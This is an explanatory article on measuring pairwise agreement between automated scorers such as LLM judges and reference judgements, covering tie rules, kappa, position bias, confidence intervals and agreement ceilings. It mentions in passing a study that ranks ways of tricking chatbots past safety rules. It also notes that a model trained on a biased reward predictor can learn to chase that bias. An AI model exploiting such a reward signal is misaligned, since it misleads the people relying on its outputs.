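# Pairwise Agreement Between Automated Scorers and Reference Judgements

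## What are a scorer, an oracle and a criterion?

Pairwise agreement measures how often an automated judge makes the same choice as a more trusted one. Suppose two research proposals compete for the same money. A language model reads both and picks the first as better. An experienced researcher, who does not see the model's answer, also reads both and picks one. If the two picks match, the pair counts as an agreement. The pairwise agreement is the share of matches over many pairs.

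Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on a large scale in *Ideation Arena*. They had language models and research agents (programs that call a language model repeatedly to draft and revise) write computer science proposals from the same titles and abstracts of earlier papers. Then 105 active researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons between pairs of proposals, without knowing which system had written which. Fourteen language models judged the same pairs. On overall quality, the best model agreed with the researchers 72.56% of the time, counting a tie as half a match. Random guessing would score 50.57%.

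The language model here is the scorer, an automated judge that rates items or picks the better of two. A scorer can also be a reward model (a network that learns to put a number on how good a response is) or a plain formula. The researcher is the oracle, the source whose judgement serves as the reference. People only have to trust an oracle more than the scorer. No oracle in actual use is infallible, despite what the word suggests.

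The criterion is the basis for comparing the two items. Chen and colleagues used five: overall quality (which idea the researcher would rather invest time and resources in), novelty (which method is more distinctive and has real substance), feasibility (which experimental design is more realistic given existing hardware and data), significance (which problem matters more) and specificity (which text gives more concrete technical detail). A proposal can win on one criterion and lose on another, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used.

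A scorer can produce a preference in two ways. In pairwise judgement, it sees both items at once. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the label of one response; many studies also allow a tie. In pointwise scoring, the scorer rates each item alone, and the preference comes from the difference between the two scores, which Sood (2026) calls the margin in *From Scores to Signs*. If proposal A gets 7.5 and proposal B gets 6, the margin is 1.5, and its positive sign means the scorer prefers A. A margin of zero means no preference.

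Some criteria don't suit comparison. The survey *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* points out that a summary is either faithful to its source or not. Asking which of two summaries is more faithful therefore makes sense only when only one of them is faithful.

### Four kinds of oracle

An answer key or an executable test leaves the least room for disagreement. A maths problem has a known answer, a program passes or fails its unit tests (small automatic checks of its behaviour), and anyone who repeats the check gets the same verdict. An experiment can also serve as an oracle. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the scorer reads two research ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot past its safety rules, and predicts which one works better on a set of benchmarks; the measured result is the oracle. *Teaching Language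 Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on the same kind of task.

What such oracles check can differ from what people want to know. An answer key can contain mistakes. A program can pass its unit tests and still have a bug that nobody thought to test for. One research idea may beat another on a benchmark because somebody implemented it more carefully.

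Most questions about a research proposal have no answer key, so a panel of experts usually judges them instead. A specialist can notice that a fluent proposal depends on a dataset that does not exist. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes how such panels work at the Spallation Neutron Source, a facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where scientists apply for time on the instruments. At most three experts read each proposal and each expert reads up to nine, so different people with different standards often score competing proposals. Fatigue, institutional ties and reading order can also skew the scores.

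Experts can also lack information. The researchers who judged novelty in *Ideation Arena* did not look anything up, so a proposal could seem new to a judge who did not know of an earlier paper with the same idea. Experts also disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts who compared the same pair of research reports agreed only 58% of the time.

A later outcome, such as a citation count, does not depend on any one person's opinion. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers in a preprint archive. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had significantly more citations. The scorer is given both titles and abstracts and must pick the more cited paper. No panel could label so many pairs, and the citing authors did not know that their citations would serve as labels.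 But citation counts also reflect fashion, the size of a field and the authors' fame, and matching by field and year only partly removes these effects.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an outcome can differ from what it stands for. Its "gold standard" for research taste is a score from 0 to 100 with seven weighted parts. Citations carry 29.5% of the weight, journal prestige 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. Together, these three parts make up more than half the weight. By this formula, a paper with twenty authors in six countries scores higher than an identical paper with one author. A scorer that agrees with this oracle may well have learned to recognise prestige rather than research taste.

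Selection can also determine which outcomes are missing. Ding and colleagues checked rankings of proposals against later publications, but only accepted proposals got instrument time, and the experts' own ranking had largely decided which were accepted. Nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have produced.

The cheapest oracle is a stronger model. In the data that Sood reanalyses, the scorer is GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the oracle is the much larger GPT-5. This is convenient for testing whether a cheap model can replace an expensive one, but the stronger model's judgements deserve only as much trust as earlier checks against people or tests justify. Language models also have biases. *IdeaScientist* (2026) measured how much model judges favour proposals from systems built on their own model family, and found that this tendency was negligible in Qwen3.6-27B and larger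 in Claude-4.8. If the scorer and oracle share such a bias, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. A language model compares the hypotheses two at a time, and each earns an Elo rating, as chess players do. The researchers note that this rating does not rest on independent ground truth, and they used expert ratings and laboratory experiments as further references.

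### A testable criterion is not "testability"

A criterion is testable if a check can settle the verdict and different judges would carry out that check in the same way. For example, whether a program passes its tests is a testable criterion. Many studies of machine-generated hypotheses also have a criterion named "testability", but there it refers to whether a hypothesis *could* be tested, which a judge normally decides by reading the text.

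The drug experiments of Gottweis and colleagues separate the two. Testability is one of Co-Scientist's default criteria: a hypothesis should be open to empirical validation within the limits that the scientist sets. Among its suggestions were existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. All of these were easy to test, since one can put the drug on leukaemia cells and count the survivors. The laboratory did so with an initial five. Three of them inhibited the cells. The other two, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, had little or no effect. The hypothesis about pravastatin was therefore perfectly testable, and on these cells it was wrong. "Does the drug inhibit these cells?" is a testable criterion, and the dish settles it. "Could someone find out?" is a question about the proposal. (Whether the drug would help a patient is a third question, which the dish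 does not settle either.)

*HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. Two language models scored 13,200 biomedical hypotheses from 1 to 5 on "experimental testability". For this criterion the paper cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. A hypothesis earns a 5 if it names an intervention, a model system, a measurable outcome and a result that would refute it, and if any precise numbers in it are justified or suitably hedged. Of the five criteria in the rubric, the models agreed most on this one. They agreed least on whether the strength of a claim matched the evidence for it, which the paper attributes to that question being more subjective.

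Both models worked from the same checklist, and the prompts had told every hypothesis-writing model to include a falsifiable prediction, so a good part of the judges' agreement was about whether the text contained the required parts. That is a real and fairly objective property of a text, but agreement on it does not establish that scorers do well on testable criteria, and it is no evidence that the models could foresee how an experiment would turn out. *BioDisco* (2025) has a similar criterion, "verifiability", on which a language model compares two hypotheses, again from the wording alone.

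### From testable to subjective

A criterion is subjective if two competent judges can disagree about it and nobody can show that either is wrong. "Testable" and "subjective" are the ends of a scale, and most criteria for judging research lie between them. The placements below are provisional.

| Criterion | What would settle a disagreement | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | An answer key, a proof checker or a test run | Testable end |
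| Feasibility | An attempt to carry out the plan | Near the testable end, if somebody makes the attempt |
| Clarity | Questions that reveal whether readers understood the text | Middle |
| Novelty | A literature search, for whether the idea exists already; nothing, for how much a small difference counts | Middle |
| Importance | Later influence, in part and after years | Towards the subjective end |
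| Interestingness | No accepted check | Subjective end |

Some evidence supports this order. In *EO-Agents* (2026), two language models rated the same hypotheses about observing the Earth from space. They agreed best on tractability (roughly, feasibility), less on novelty and only weakly on importance. When the models also saw a description of the available data, exact matches on importance rose from 37% to 63%, which suggests that missing information had caused some of the disagreement. But agreement corrected for chance rose only from 0.14 to 0.24, which is still low. Agreement between two models also doesn't show that either would agree with an expert.

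Feasibility is harder to place on this scale. The researchers in *Ideation Arena* declared ties most often on significance (19.24% of comparisons), as one would expect of a subjective criterion. But feasibility was close behind at 18.32%, and it was the criterion on which the language models agreed least with the researchers. This is probably because nobody carried out the proposals. Judges therefore had to predict feasibility, and predictions can differ even when the question has a definite answer. A criterion's place on the scale thus depends on the oracle as well as on the criterion's name.

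Tong and colleagues treat importance as less subjective than this. They appeal to David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they define a paper's potential impact as the citations it is expected to gather over time. This definition makes importance testable once the citations have had time to accumulate, but it also replaces importance with citations, which have their own faults.

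Interestingness can undergo the same change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) studies methods for describing how two language models behave differently. It calls interestingness inherently subjective, then has a language model score it from 1 to 5, with sample descriptions for scores of 1, 3 and 5. The samples make the scores more repeatable, but they also replace the general notion with what the people who chose the samples found interesting.

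### Where the practice comes from and why the check matters

Pairwise comparison is much older than language models. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He first required specifying what the judge is to compare, which this report calls the criterion. He also observed that the same judge, given the same pair twice, does not always make the same choice.

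Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the distance between specimens. The more often judges prefer one specimen to another, the further apart the two must lie. In the simplest version of the law, if 76% of judgements favour specimen A over B, then A lies about one unit above B, where the unit is the spread of impressions that a single specimen produces. If 76% also favour B over C, then A should lie two units above C and be preferred in about 92% of judgements between them, which anyone can check. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" but stressed that the method still allows such checks of consistency.

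Language models took over as judges in the early 2020s. An early case was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to be harmless, in which a language model picked the less harmful of two responses and its picks became training data. Zheng and colleagues (2023) then checked such judges against human preferences using MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, an approach that later work followed. They reported strong agreement between GPT-4 and human preferences, but also a bias towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position. They also found that two humans agreed about 63% of the time counting ties and 81% without them. Work such as *MindTailor* (2026), on emotional support by chatbots, still uses these figures for comparison.

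People use automated scorers mainly because they are cheap. Ding and colleagues estimate that one human review of a proposal costs about $55 and one comparison by a language model costs $0.0046. Fifty proposals make 1,225 possible pairs, so a model can compare every pair for under $6, while one human review of each proposal would cost about $2,750. Scorers are therefore used for decisions that experts don't have time to make. Co-Scientist's tournament picked the thirty drug candidates that oncologists then reviewed. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a language model compares ideas from rival systems on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, and these comparisons determine which system is rated best. As a check, two researchers judged ideas on ten topics.

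Researchers also use scorers to train other models. Tong and colleagues used their citation predictor to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model writes a group of ideas, the predictor compares each with all the others, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the predictor favours fashionable topics more than the oracle does, the second model can learn to propose them.

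## How is pairwise agreement calculated?

The calculation is mostly counting. In a constructed example, an oracle ranks five research proposals from A (best) to E (worst). For simplicity, the ranking is the same for testability and interestingness. The scorer rates each proposal on its own from 1 to 10, giving A to E scores of 9, 7, 8, 3 and 3 for testability, and 6, 8, 5, 7 and 4 for interestingness.

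Five proposals make ten pairs. In each pair, the oracle picks the proposal that comes earlier in the alphabet, and the scorer picks the one with the higher score.

| Pair | Testability scores | Result | Interestingness scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9, 7 | agree | 6, 8 | disagree |
| A and C | 9, 8 | agree | 6, 5 | agree |
| A and D | 9, 3 | agree | 6, 7 | disagree |
| A and E | 9, 3 | agree | 6, 4 | agree |
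| B and C | 7, 8 | disagree | 8, 5 | agree |
| B and D | 7, 3 | agree | 8, 7 | agree |
| B and E | 7, 3 | agree | 8, 4 | agree |
| C and D | 8, 3 | agree | 5, 7 | disagree |
| C and E | 8, 3 | agree | 5, 4 | agree |
| D and E | 3, 3 | tie | 7, 4 | agree |

For interestingness, 7 pairs agree and 3 disagree, so the agreement is 70%. For testability, 8 agree, 1 disagrees and 1 is a tie, because D and E both got a 3. The agreement for testability therefore depends on how one counts the tie.

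| Rule for ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 8 ÷ 9 | 89% |
| Count each as half a match | 8.5 ÷ 10 | 85% |
| Count each as an error | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |

Dropping ties measures how often the scorer is right when it gives the two items different scores. Counting ties as half correct gives the agreement expected if a coin flip broke every tie. Counting them as errors measures how often the scorer picks the item the oracle prefers without a tie-break.

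When one pair in ten is a tie, the rule for counting ties can change the agreement figure by nine points, and more ties can change it much further. Suppose a scorer declares a tie on 60 of 100 pairs and matches the oracle on 38 of the other 40. Its agreement is 95% if ties are excluded, 68% if each tie counts as half a match, and 38% if ties count as disagreements. The 95% alone would make the scorer look excellent, although it doesn't pick a winner on most of the pairs.

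### Correcting for chance

A coin flip would match the oracle on half of the pairs, so the useful part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%. An agreement of 75% is only halfway along it. A scorer would reach 75% if it gave the oracle's answer on half of the pairs (50% of the total) and flipped a coin on the rest, matching half of those by chance (25%).

The formula 2 × agreement − 1 turns this into a scale from 0 for coin flipping to 1 for a perfect match. An agreement of 75% becomes 0.5, the 70% for interestingness becomes 0.4, and the 85% for testability becomes 0.7. (If the oracle's own raters disagree, even the best possible scorer falls short of 1.)

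Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, makes a similar correction without assuming that chance means 50%:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept its overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. If both pick the first item half of the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (agreement − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, which equals 2 × agreement − 1. Chance agreement is still 0.5 if only one of the two raters splits evenly, so the same formula applies.

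The shortcut came close to the actual kappa in *CWF* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), where a language model chose between popular science articles from six writing systems. The model matched the readers' preferences in 87.8% of decisions, and kappa was 0.754, against 0.756 from the shortcut. Papers often grade kappa on a scale by Landis and Koch, in which "moderate" agreement starts at 0.41 and "substantial" at 0.61. With two evenly split options, those thresholds correspond to about 71% and 81% agreement.

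*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one option usually wins. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one answer from a new system and one from an old system. The oracle prefers the new system in 90 pairs, the scorer also prefers it in 90, and the two agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. The low kappa is reasonable because a scorer that always picked the new system would also reach 90% agreement.

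But kappa depends on how we label the options. If we show the two answers in each of the same 100 pairs in random order and record each pick as "first" or "second" instead of "new" or "old", the picks split about evenly and kappa rises to about 0.8, even though the judgements are the same. A kappa for pairs therefore means little unless the report gives the labels.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, avoid ordinary kappa for this reason. When they measured agreement between two human annotators, most pairs had the same label, so they reported a variant that fixes chance agreement at 50%. The annotators' 92.0% agreement becomes 0.840, which is again 2 × agreement − 1. The variant is more stable than kappa, but it doesn't show when a scorer could do just as well by always giving the most common label.

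Kendall's tau compares two rankings. The simplest version, tau-a, subtracts the number of disagreeing pairs from the number of agreeing pairs and divides by the number of all pairs. In the example, this gives (8 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7 for testability and (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4 for interestingness. These values match the earlier ones because tau-a equals 2 × agreement − 1 if ties count as half and the oracle has no ties of its own.

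Another version, tau-b, adjusts for ties by dividing by a smaller number. For testability, it is 7 ÷ √(10 × 9), or about 0.74. If neither side has ties, the two versions are equal. One model that Fu and colleagues tested ordered 13 of 15 pairs of systems as the readers did, which gives 86.7% agreement and a tau-b of (13 − 2) ÷ 15 = 0.733.

Tau can also refer to a different calculation. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 81.3% agreement, a kappa of 0.64 and a tau of 0.55 for the same 400 pairs. Here tau measures whether the model's margin for one side tends to be larger when people voted for that side, rather than comparing two rankings of items, so one can't convert it into the 81.3%.

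AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits an oracle that only sorts items into two groups, such as funded and rejected. It is the chance that a randomly picked item from the chosen group gets a higher score than one from the other group, counting ties as half. Suppose the oracle funds A and B and rejects C, D and E, which gives six pairs of a funded and a rejected proposal. The scorer orders five of the six pairs correctly on each criterion. Its mistake is on B and C for testability, and on A and D for interestingness. AUROC is therefore 83% for both criteria, although pairwise agreement was 85% for testability and 70% for interestingness. AUROC doesn't count pairs within a group, and two of the three mistakes on interestingness were in such pairs.

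Comparing pairs also hides some errors in the scores. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that marks every answer 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores correlate with theirs at 0.95, but kappa on the scores is only 0.45. In a pair, the 0.3 cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. This is convenient if the scorer only has to choose between items, but if someone uses the scores to decide which proposals pass a fixed mark, pairwise agreement will not show that the scorer is too harsh.

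### When is a tie a match?

If the oracle can also declare a tie, there are three possible labels and two common ways to count agreement. Exact agreement is the share of all pairs that the scorer and the oracle label the same way, so a tie matches only a tie. Directional agreement is the same share, calculated after leaving out every pair that either of them called a tie.

*MindTailor* reports both exact and directional agreement for its three model judges of emotional support. Any two models agreed exactly on 66% to 76% of pairs and directionally on 82% to 91%. The models agreed with human experts exactly on 49% to 69% of pairs and directionally on 58% to 77%.

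Exact agreement of 66% and directional agreement of 82% imply that one or both models had a tie on at least about a fifth of the pairs. The models almost never answered "tie" in single comparisons, so the ties probably arose when the researchers combined six judgements of each pair, three in each order, and the judgements split evenly.

Part of the range in agreement with human experts comes from how the researchers turned the experts' answers into preferences. The experts had rated each response on four qualities and also ranked the responses overall. With the same experts and the same model choices, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 60% exact agreement when the researchers used the average ratings and 49% when they used the ranking.

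Tie rates also differ by criterion. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) studied replies that argue against hateful posts. Experts had scored each reply on short scales, and the paper derived a preference for each pair from the two scores. When both replies answered the same post, 49% to 54% of the pairs were ties, depending on the criterion. When the replies answered different posts, ties ranged from 38% for aggressiveness to 53% for coherence. On coherence for replies to the same post, a model that always answered "tie" would reach 50% exact agreement with a kappa of 0, while a model that picked one of the three labels at random would reach 33% agreement.

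*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ties can also raise the agreement between two scorers. If two scorers judge pairs at random, each choosing "tie" 70% of the time and each item 15% of the time, they agree on about 54% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.15 × 0.15).

Whether a judge should call a tie depends on the pair. Zhao and colleagues paired answers with and without citations, then gave model judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore the citations. A tie was correct if the answers were otherwise equivalent, and a reasonable expression of doubt if the difference was so slight that people also hesitated. But the strict instructions also produced ties on pairs where the answer without citations had a more complete chain of reasoning, a difference that both human annotators had recognised in 91 of 100 cases. Excluding these ties from the agreement calculation would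 hide the errors that the instructions caused.

In machine translation, an automatic metric with many decimal places almost never gives two translations the same score, so it misses almost every pair that people call a tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed giving metrics credit for correctly predicted ties. They treated any score difference below a threshold as a tie and chose the threshold that gave the highest agreement. The same method works for a scorer's margins, though the threshold should come from separate pairs, or the measured agreement will be too high.

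### Which pairs go into the count?

Pairs with a large difference in quality are easier to order correctly. In the five-proposal example, four pairs are neighbours in the oracle's ranking (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E). The testability scores agree with the oracle on 62.5% of these pairs, counting the tie as half, and on 100% of the six pairs that are at least two places apart. The interestingness scores agree on 50% of the neighbouring pairs and 83% of the others. A researcher who drops close pairs will therefore report higher agreement for the same scorer.

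There can be good reasons to drop close pairs. A tiny difference in the oracle's ratings may be noise, and Tong and colleagues avoided comparing nearly equal papers by requiring one paper in each pair to have significantly more citations. But the result then applies only to pairs with such a gap. When Fu and colleagues treated differences of less than 0.05 points in the readers' ratings as ties, agreement rose from 84.4% to 88.9%. They conclude that most disagreements involved systems that were nearly tied. However, they had only 45 pairs, so the rise amounts to just two pairs.

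Agreement also depends on whether both items answer the same prompt. In the study by Alali and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.245 on coherence when both replies answered the same hateful post. When they answered different posts, its kappa was 0.059, although the researchers had matched the posts by target group and the replies by strategy. One possible reason is that an expert's 2 for a reply to one post doesn't mean quite the same as a 2 for a reply to another.

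Comparing answers to different prompts can also raise agreement. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt each get five answers, and every answer to the easy one is better than every answer to the hard one. A scorer that gives higher scores to answers to the easy prompt, but otherwise scores at random, gets all 25 pairs across the two prompts right. It also gets about half of the 20 pairs within a prompt right by chance. Its overall agreement is about 35 ÷ 45, or 78%, yet it is no better than chance at picking the best answer to a given prompt.

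Even if only answers to the same prompt are paired, prompts with many answers can dominate the result, because two answers make one pair but ten make 45. Alali and colleagues had 454 pairs from 269 posts with two to ten replies each, so one post with ten replies supplied about a tenth of the pairs. Averaging agreement within each prompt, then across prompts, gives every prompt the same weight.

Pooling pairs with other kinds of judgement can hide how often a scorer agrees with people on the pairs. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge of web applications with human reviewers on 726 pass-or-fail checks and 15 pairs. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 83.47% of the checks and 86.67% of the pairs, or 83.54% overall. There were so few pairs that the overall figure would still be above 81% if the judge had disagreed with them on every pair.

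An "item" can be a single text or a system, whose score is averaged over many texts. Averages are less noisy, so they are usually easier to rank. A scorer that ranks systems well may therefore still be poor at judging which of two individual texts is better.

### Position bias

Position bias, the tendency to favour the item shown first (or second), affects only scorers that receive both items at once. The standard test is to show each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A consistent scorer picks the same item both times, so its answer switches between "first" and "second", while a tie stays a tie.

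Ai and colleagues ran this test on eight leading models, which compared two versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their decisions. In contrast, the model judge in the study by Fu and colleagues was consistent in 96.7% of cases. Much of the difference probably comes from the items, because position bias affects decisions most when the options differ little. The typical advertisement had 25 words and the typical answer 194, so the two versions were nearly identical, whereas Fu and colleagues compared articles from different systems.

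If a scorer always picks the first item when it can't determine which item is better, its agreement depends on how researchers order the pairs. These guesses all count as matches if the better item comes first in every pair, and as errors if it always comes second. A random order removes this distortion on average, but half of the guesses will still match by luck, and nobody can tell which matches those are.

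Judging every pair in both orders reveals which picks depend on the order. Suppose a scorer changes its pick on 25 of 100 pairs, and matches the oracle on 60 of the other 75. The reversals can be counted as ties, and agreement then depends on how ties are handled, as discussed at the start of this section. It is 80% if they are dropped, 72.5% if each counts as half an agreement, and 60% if each counts as an error. Judging both orders doubles the number of judgements. It also doesn't address other biases, such as a preference for length, because a scorer that always prefers the longer text makes the same pick in both orders.

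Ai and colleagues estimate the size of the bias with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength and makes its chance of winning proportional to that strength. They multiply the strength of the option shown first by e^δ, where δ is the effect of order, and add a separate term for ties. Order makes no difference when δ is 0. If δ is 0.5, the first of two equally strong options wins about 62% of the time, ignoring ties.

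### How uncertain is the figure?

If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an agreement rate p from n pairs is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. For an observed agreement of 75%:

| Independent pairs | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 60% to 90% |
| 100 | 67% to 83% |
| 800 | 72% to 78% |

Thirty pairs are too few to tell whether a scorer is one fifth or four fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A hundred pairs are still too few to confidently distinguish 70% agreement from 75%.

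The formula works badly for very small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which Zhao and colleagues use for extreme rates, works better in both cases. For Qiao and colleagues, 13 of 15 pairs matched, which gives a Wilson interval of about 62% to 96%.

Pairs that share items are not independent, because one misjudged item can cause several disagreements. The true interval is therefore usually wider than one that assumes independence. In the five-proposal example, each proposal appears in four of the ten pairs. If the scorer had given A a 9 for interestingness instead of a 6, there would have been two fewer disagreements, and agreement would have risen from 70% to 90%. Ai and colleagues get six pairs from every conversation by comparing four versions of the same answer, so their 1,548 pairs per condition come from only 258 conversations.

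The usual solution is a cluster bootstrap. Prompts are drawn at random with replacement, each with all its pairs, until there are as many as in the original set. Some prompts therefore appear more than once and others not at all. The agreement is then recalculated, and after thousands of repetitions the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Alali and colleagues did this 10,000 times with hateful posts and all their replies, and got an interval of 0.198 to 0.301 around the kappa of 0.245. If all items answer the same prompt, one can draw items instead and ignore pairs of an item with itself. Drawing single pairs is enough only if each pair has its own prompt and items.

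Treating related decisions as independent can make the confidence interval much too narrow. Fu and colleagues base their 87.8% on 2,700 decisions. If these were independent, the interval would extend about one point to each side. But they come from 30 topics for each of three groups of readers, with every pair judged in both orders. In the extreme case where all 30 decisions for a topic and reader group are right or wrong together, there are only 90 independent observations, and the interval extends about seven points to each side. The correct width is probably somewhere in between. Neither interval shows how well the judge would do on articles by another system, because only six systems wrote the articles.

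With few items, even a correct interval may be too wide to be useful. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured how well human examiners agreed on 15 items from a Thai bar exam. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can be used with several raters, was 0.36, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.71. This interval includes both no agreement beyond chance and fairly good agreement.

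A comparison of two scorers should apply the bootstrap to the difference between them on the same pairs. Both scorers tend to find the same pairs hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this shared difficulty.

### What a report of agreement must state

Readers can't infer most of these choices from a percentage alone. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its formulas could identify which of two models had written the better assessment of a paper's novelty. On 100 samples, the formulas agreed with human preferences 78% of the time. The passage reporting this result doesn't give a confidence interval or a rule for ties. If the samples are independent, the interval is roughly 70% to 86%, but readers can't work out how much a different tie rule would change the 78%.

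To let others interpret and compare the result, a report should state:

- the criterion and the exact question that the scorer and the oracle answered;
- who or what the oracle was, and how the researchers turned its ratings into preferences;
- how many pairs, items and prompts there were, how the researchers chose the pairs, and whether they required a minimum gap or compared items across prompts;
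- how often each side declared a tie on each criterion, and how those ties counted;
- what a random scorer, and one that always gives the commonest label, would reach under the same rules;
- whether the scorer saw both orders, how often its choice changed, and what happened to those pairs;
- how often two people agreed on the same pairs, under the same tie rule;
- a confidence interval, and whether it comes from resampling pairs, items or prompts.

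## How high can agreement go when the experts themselves disagree?

No scorer can match every expert when the experts disagree. Suppose 70% of the experts in a field prefer proposal A to proposal B, and the oracle is one of these experts, drawn at random. A scorer that picks A matches the oracle 70% of the time, one that picks B matches it 30% of the time, and one that sometimes picks each matches it at a rate in between. The agreement ceiling for this pair, the highest agreement any scorer could reach with this oracle, is therefore 70%.

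More generally, suppose a share p of experts prefer A and the scorer picks A with probability q. The scorer then agrees with a randomly chosen expert with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is linear in q, so its maximum is at q = 0 or q = 1, and the ceiling is max(p, 1 − p).

Two experts drawn at random agree less often than that. Both prefer A with probability p², and both prefer B with probability (1 − p)², so human–human agreement is p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.7, this is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%.

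| Share preferring A | Two random experts | Best scorer and one expert | Best scorer and a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 99% |

Researchers rarely know p for each pair, because estimating it takes many experts per pair. But if human–human agreement over a whole set of pairs is h, the ceiling lies between h and (1 + √(2h − 1)) ÷ 2. It is at the top of this range if experts split in the same proportion on every pair, and at the bottom if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In *The Alien Space of Science*, two experts agreed 58% of the time. If they always picked a side, the ceiling is between 58% and 70%, so a scorer with 65% agreement could be close to the best possible.

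A scorer can thus agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, without judging better than they do. In the 70% example, a scorer that always gives the commonest answer beats human–human agreement by 12 points simply because it never departs from the majority. Now suppose that B is in fact the better proposal, and most experts prefer A because they share a mistaken belief about a method. Then 30% of the experts are right about this pair, and the scorer is wrong. (Such errors in the oracle also distort estimates of a scorer's accuracy, which is a later topic.)

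### Comparing scorers and people with the same reference

Many studies combine several experts into a majority vote, which raises the highest agreement a scorer can reach. With p = 0.7, at least two of three experts prefer A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. A scorer that always picks A will therefore match the panel 78% of the time.

Comparing this 78% with the 58% agreement between two individuals would be misleading, because a panel is easier to match than a single person. A randomly chosen fourth expert would match the panel 61% of the time, so a scorer that behaved exactly like that expert would seem to beat the human figure of 58%.

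The scorer and the human must therefore be compared with the same reference, and the human must be held out, meaning their own judgement is not part of it. In this example, an expert on the panel of three matches its verdict 79% of the time, more than any outsider could, because the expert's own vote helps decide it. A study of Indic languages in the next section applies this rule of matched references.

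Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the rule into a statistical test. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough:

1. Leave out one person and use the others' labels as the reference.
2. For each item, check whether the scorer or the left-out person matches more of the others. If they are level, both get credit.
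3. Test whether the scorer's share of credits is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the scorer's lower cost. The suggested ε is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The scorer passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions mentioned earlier, GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of items, while two human experts agreed with each other on 66%. These figures use different references, so they don't establish that GPT-4o was as good as a human judge. In the alternative annotator test, none of the six models, including GPT-4o, won against any of the three experts, even with an allowance of 0.2.

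GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of items, but a perfect imitation of a typical expert would do so on at least 83%. Ties count for both sides, and the imitation would choose the same label as the left-out expert on about 66% of items. It would also do at least as well on half of the rest.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for labels such as "A is better", the best possible judge in their test always gives the majority label, which is also the strategy that reaches the agreement ceiling. Passing the test therefore means that a scorer reflects the group's shared opinion about as well as one of its members does. This is a low standard if the group's members are careless or unqualified.

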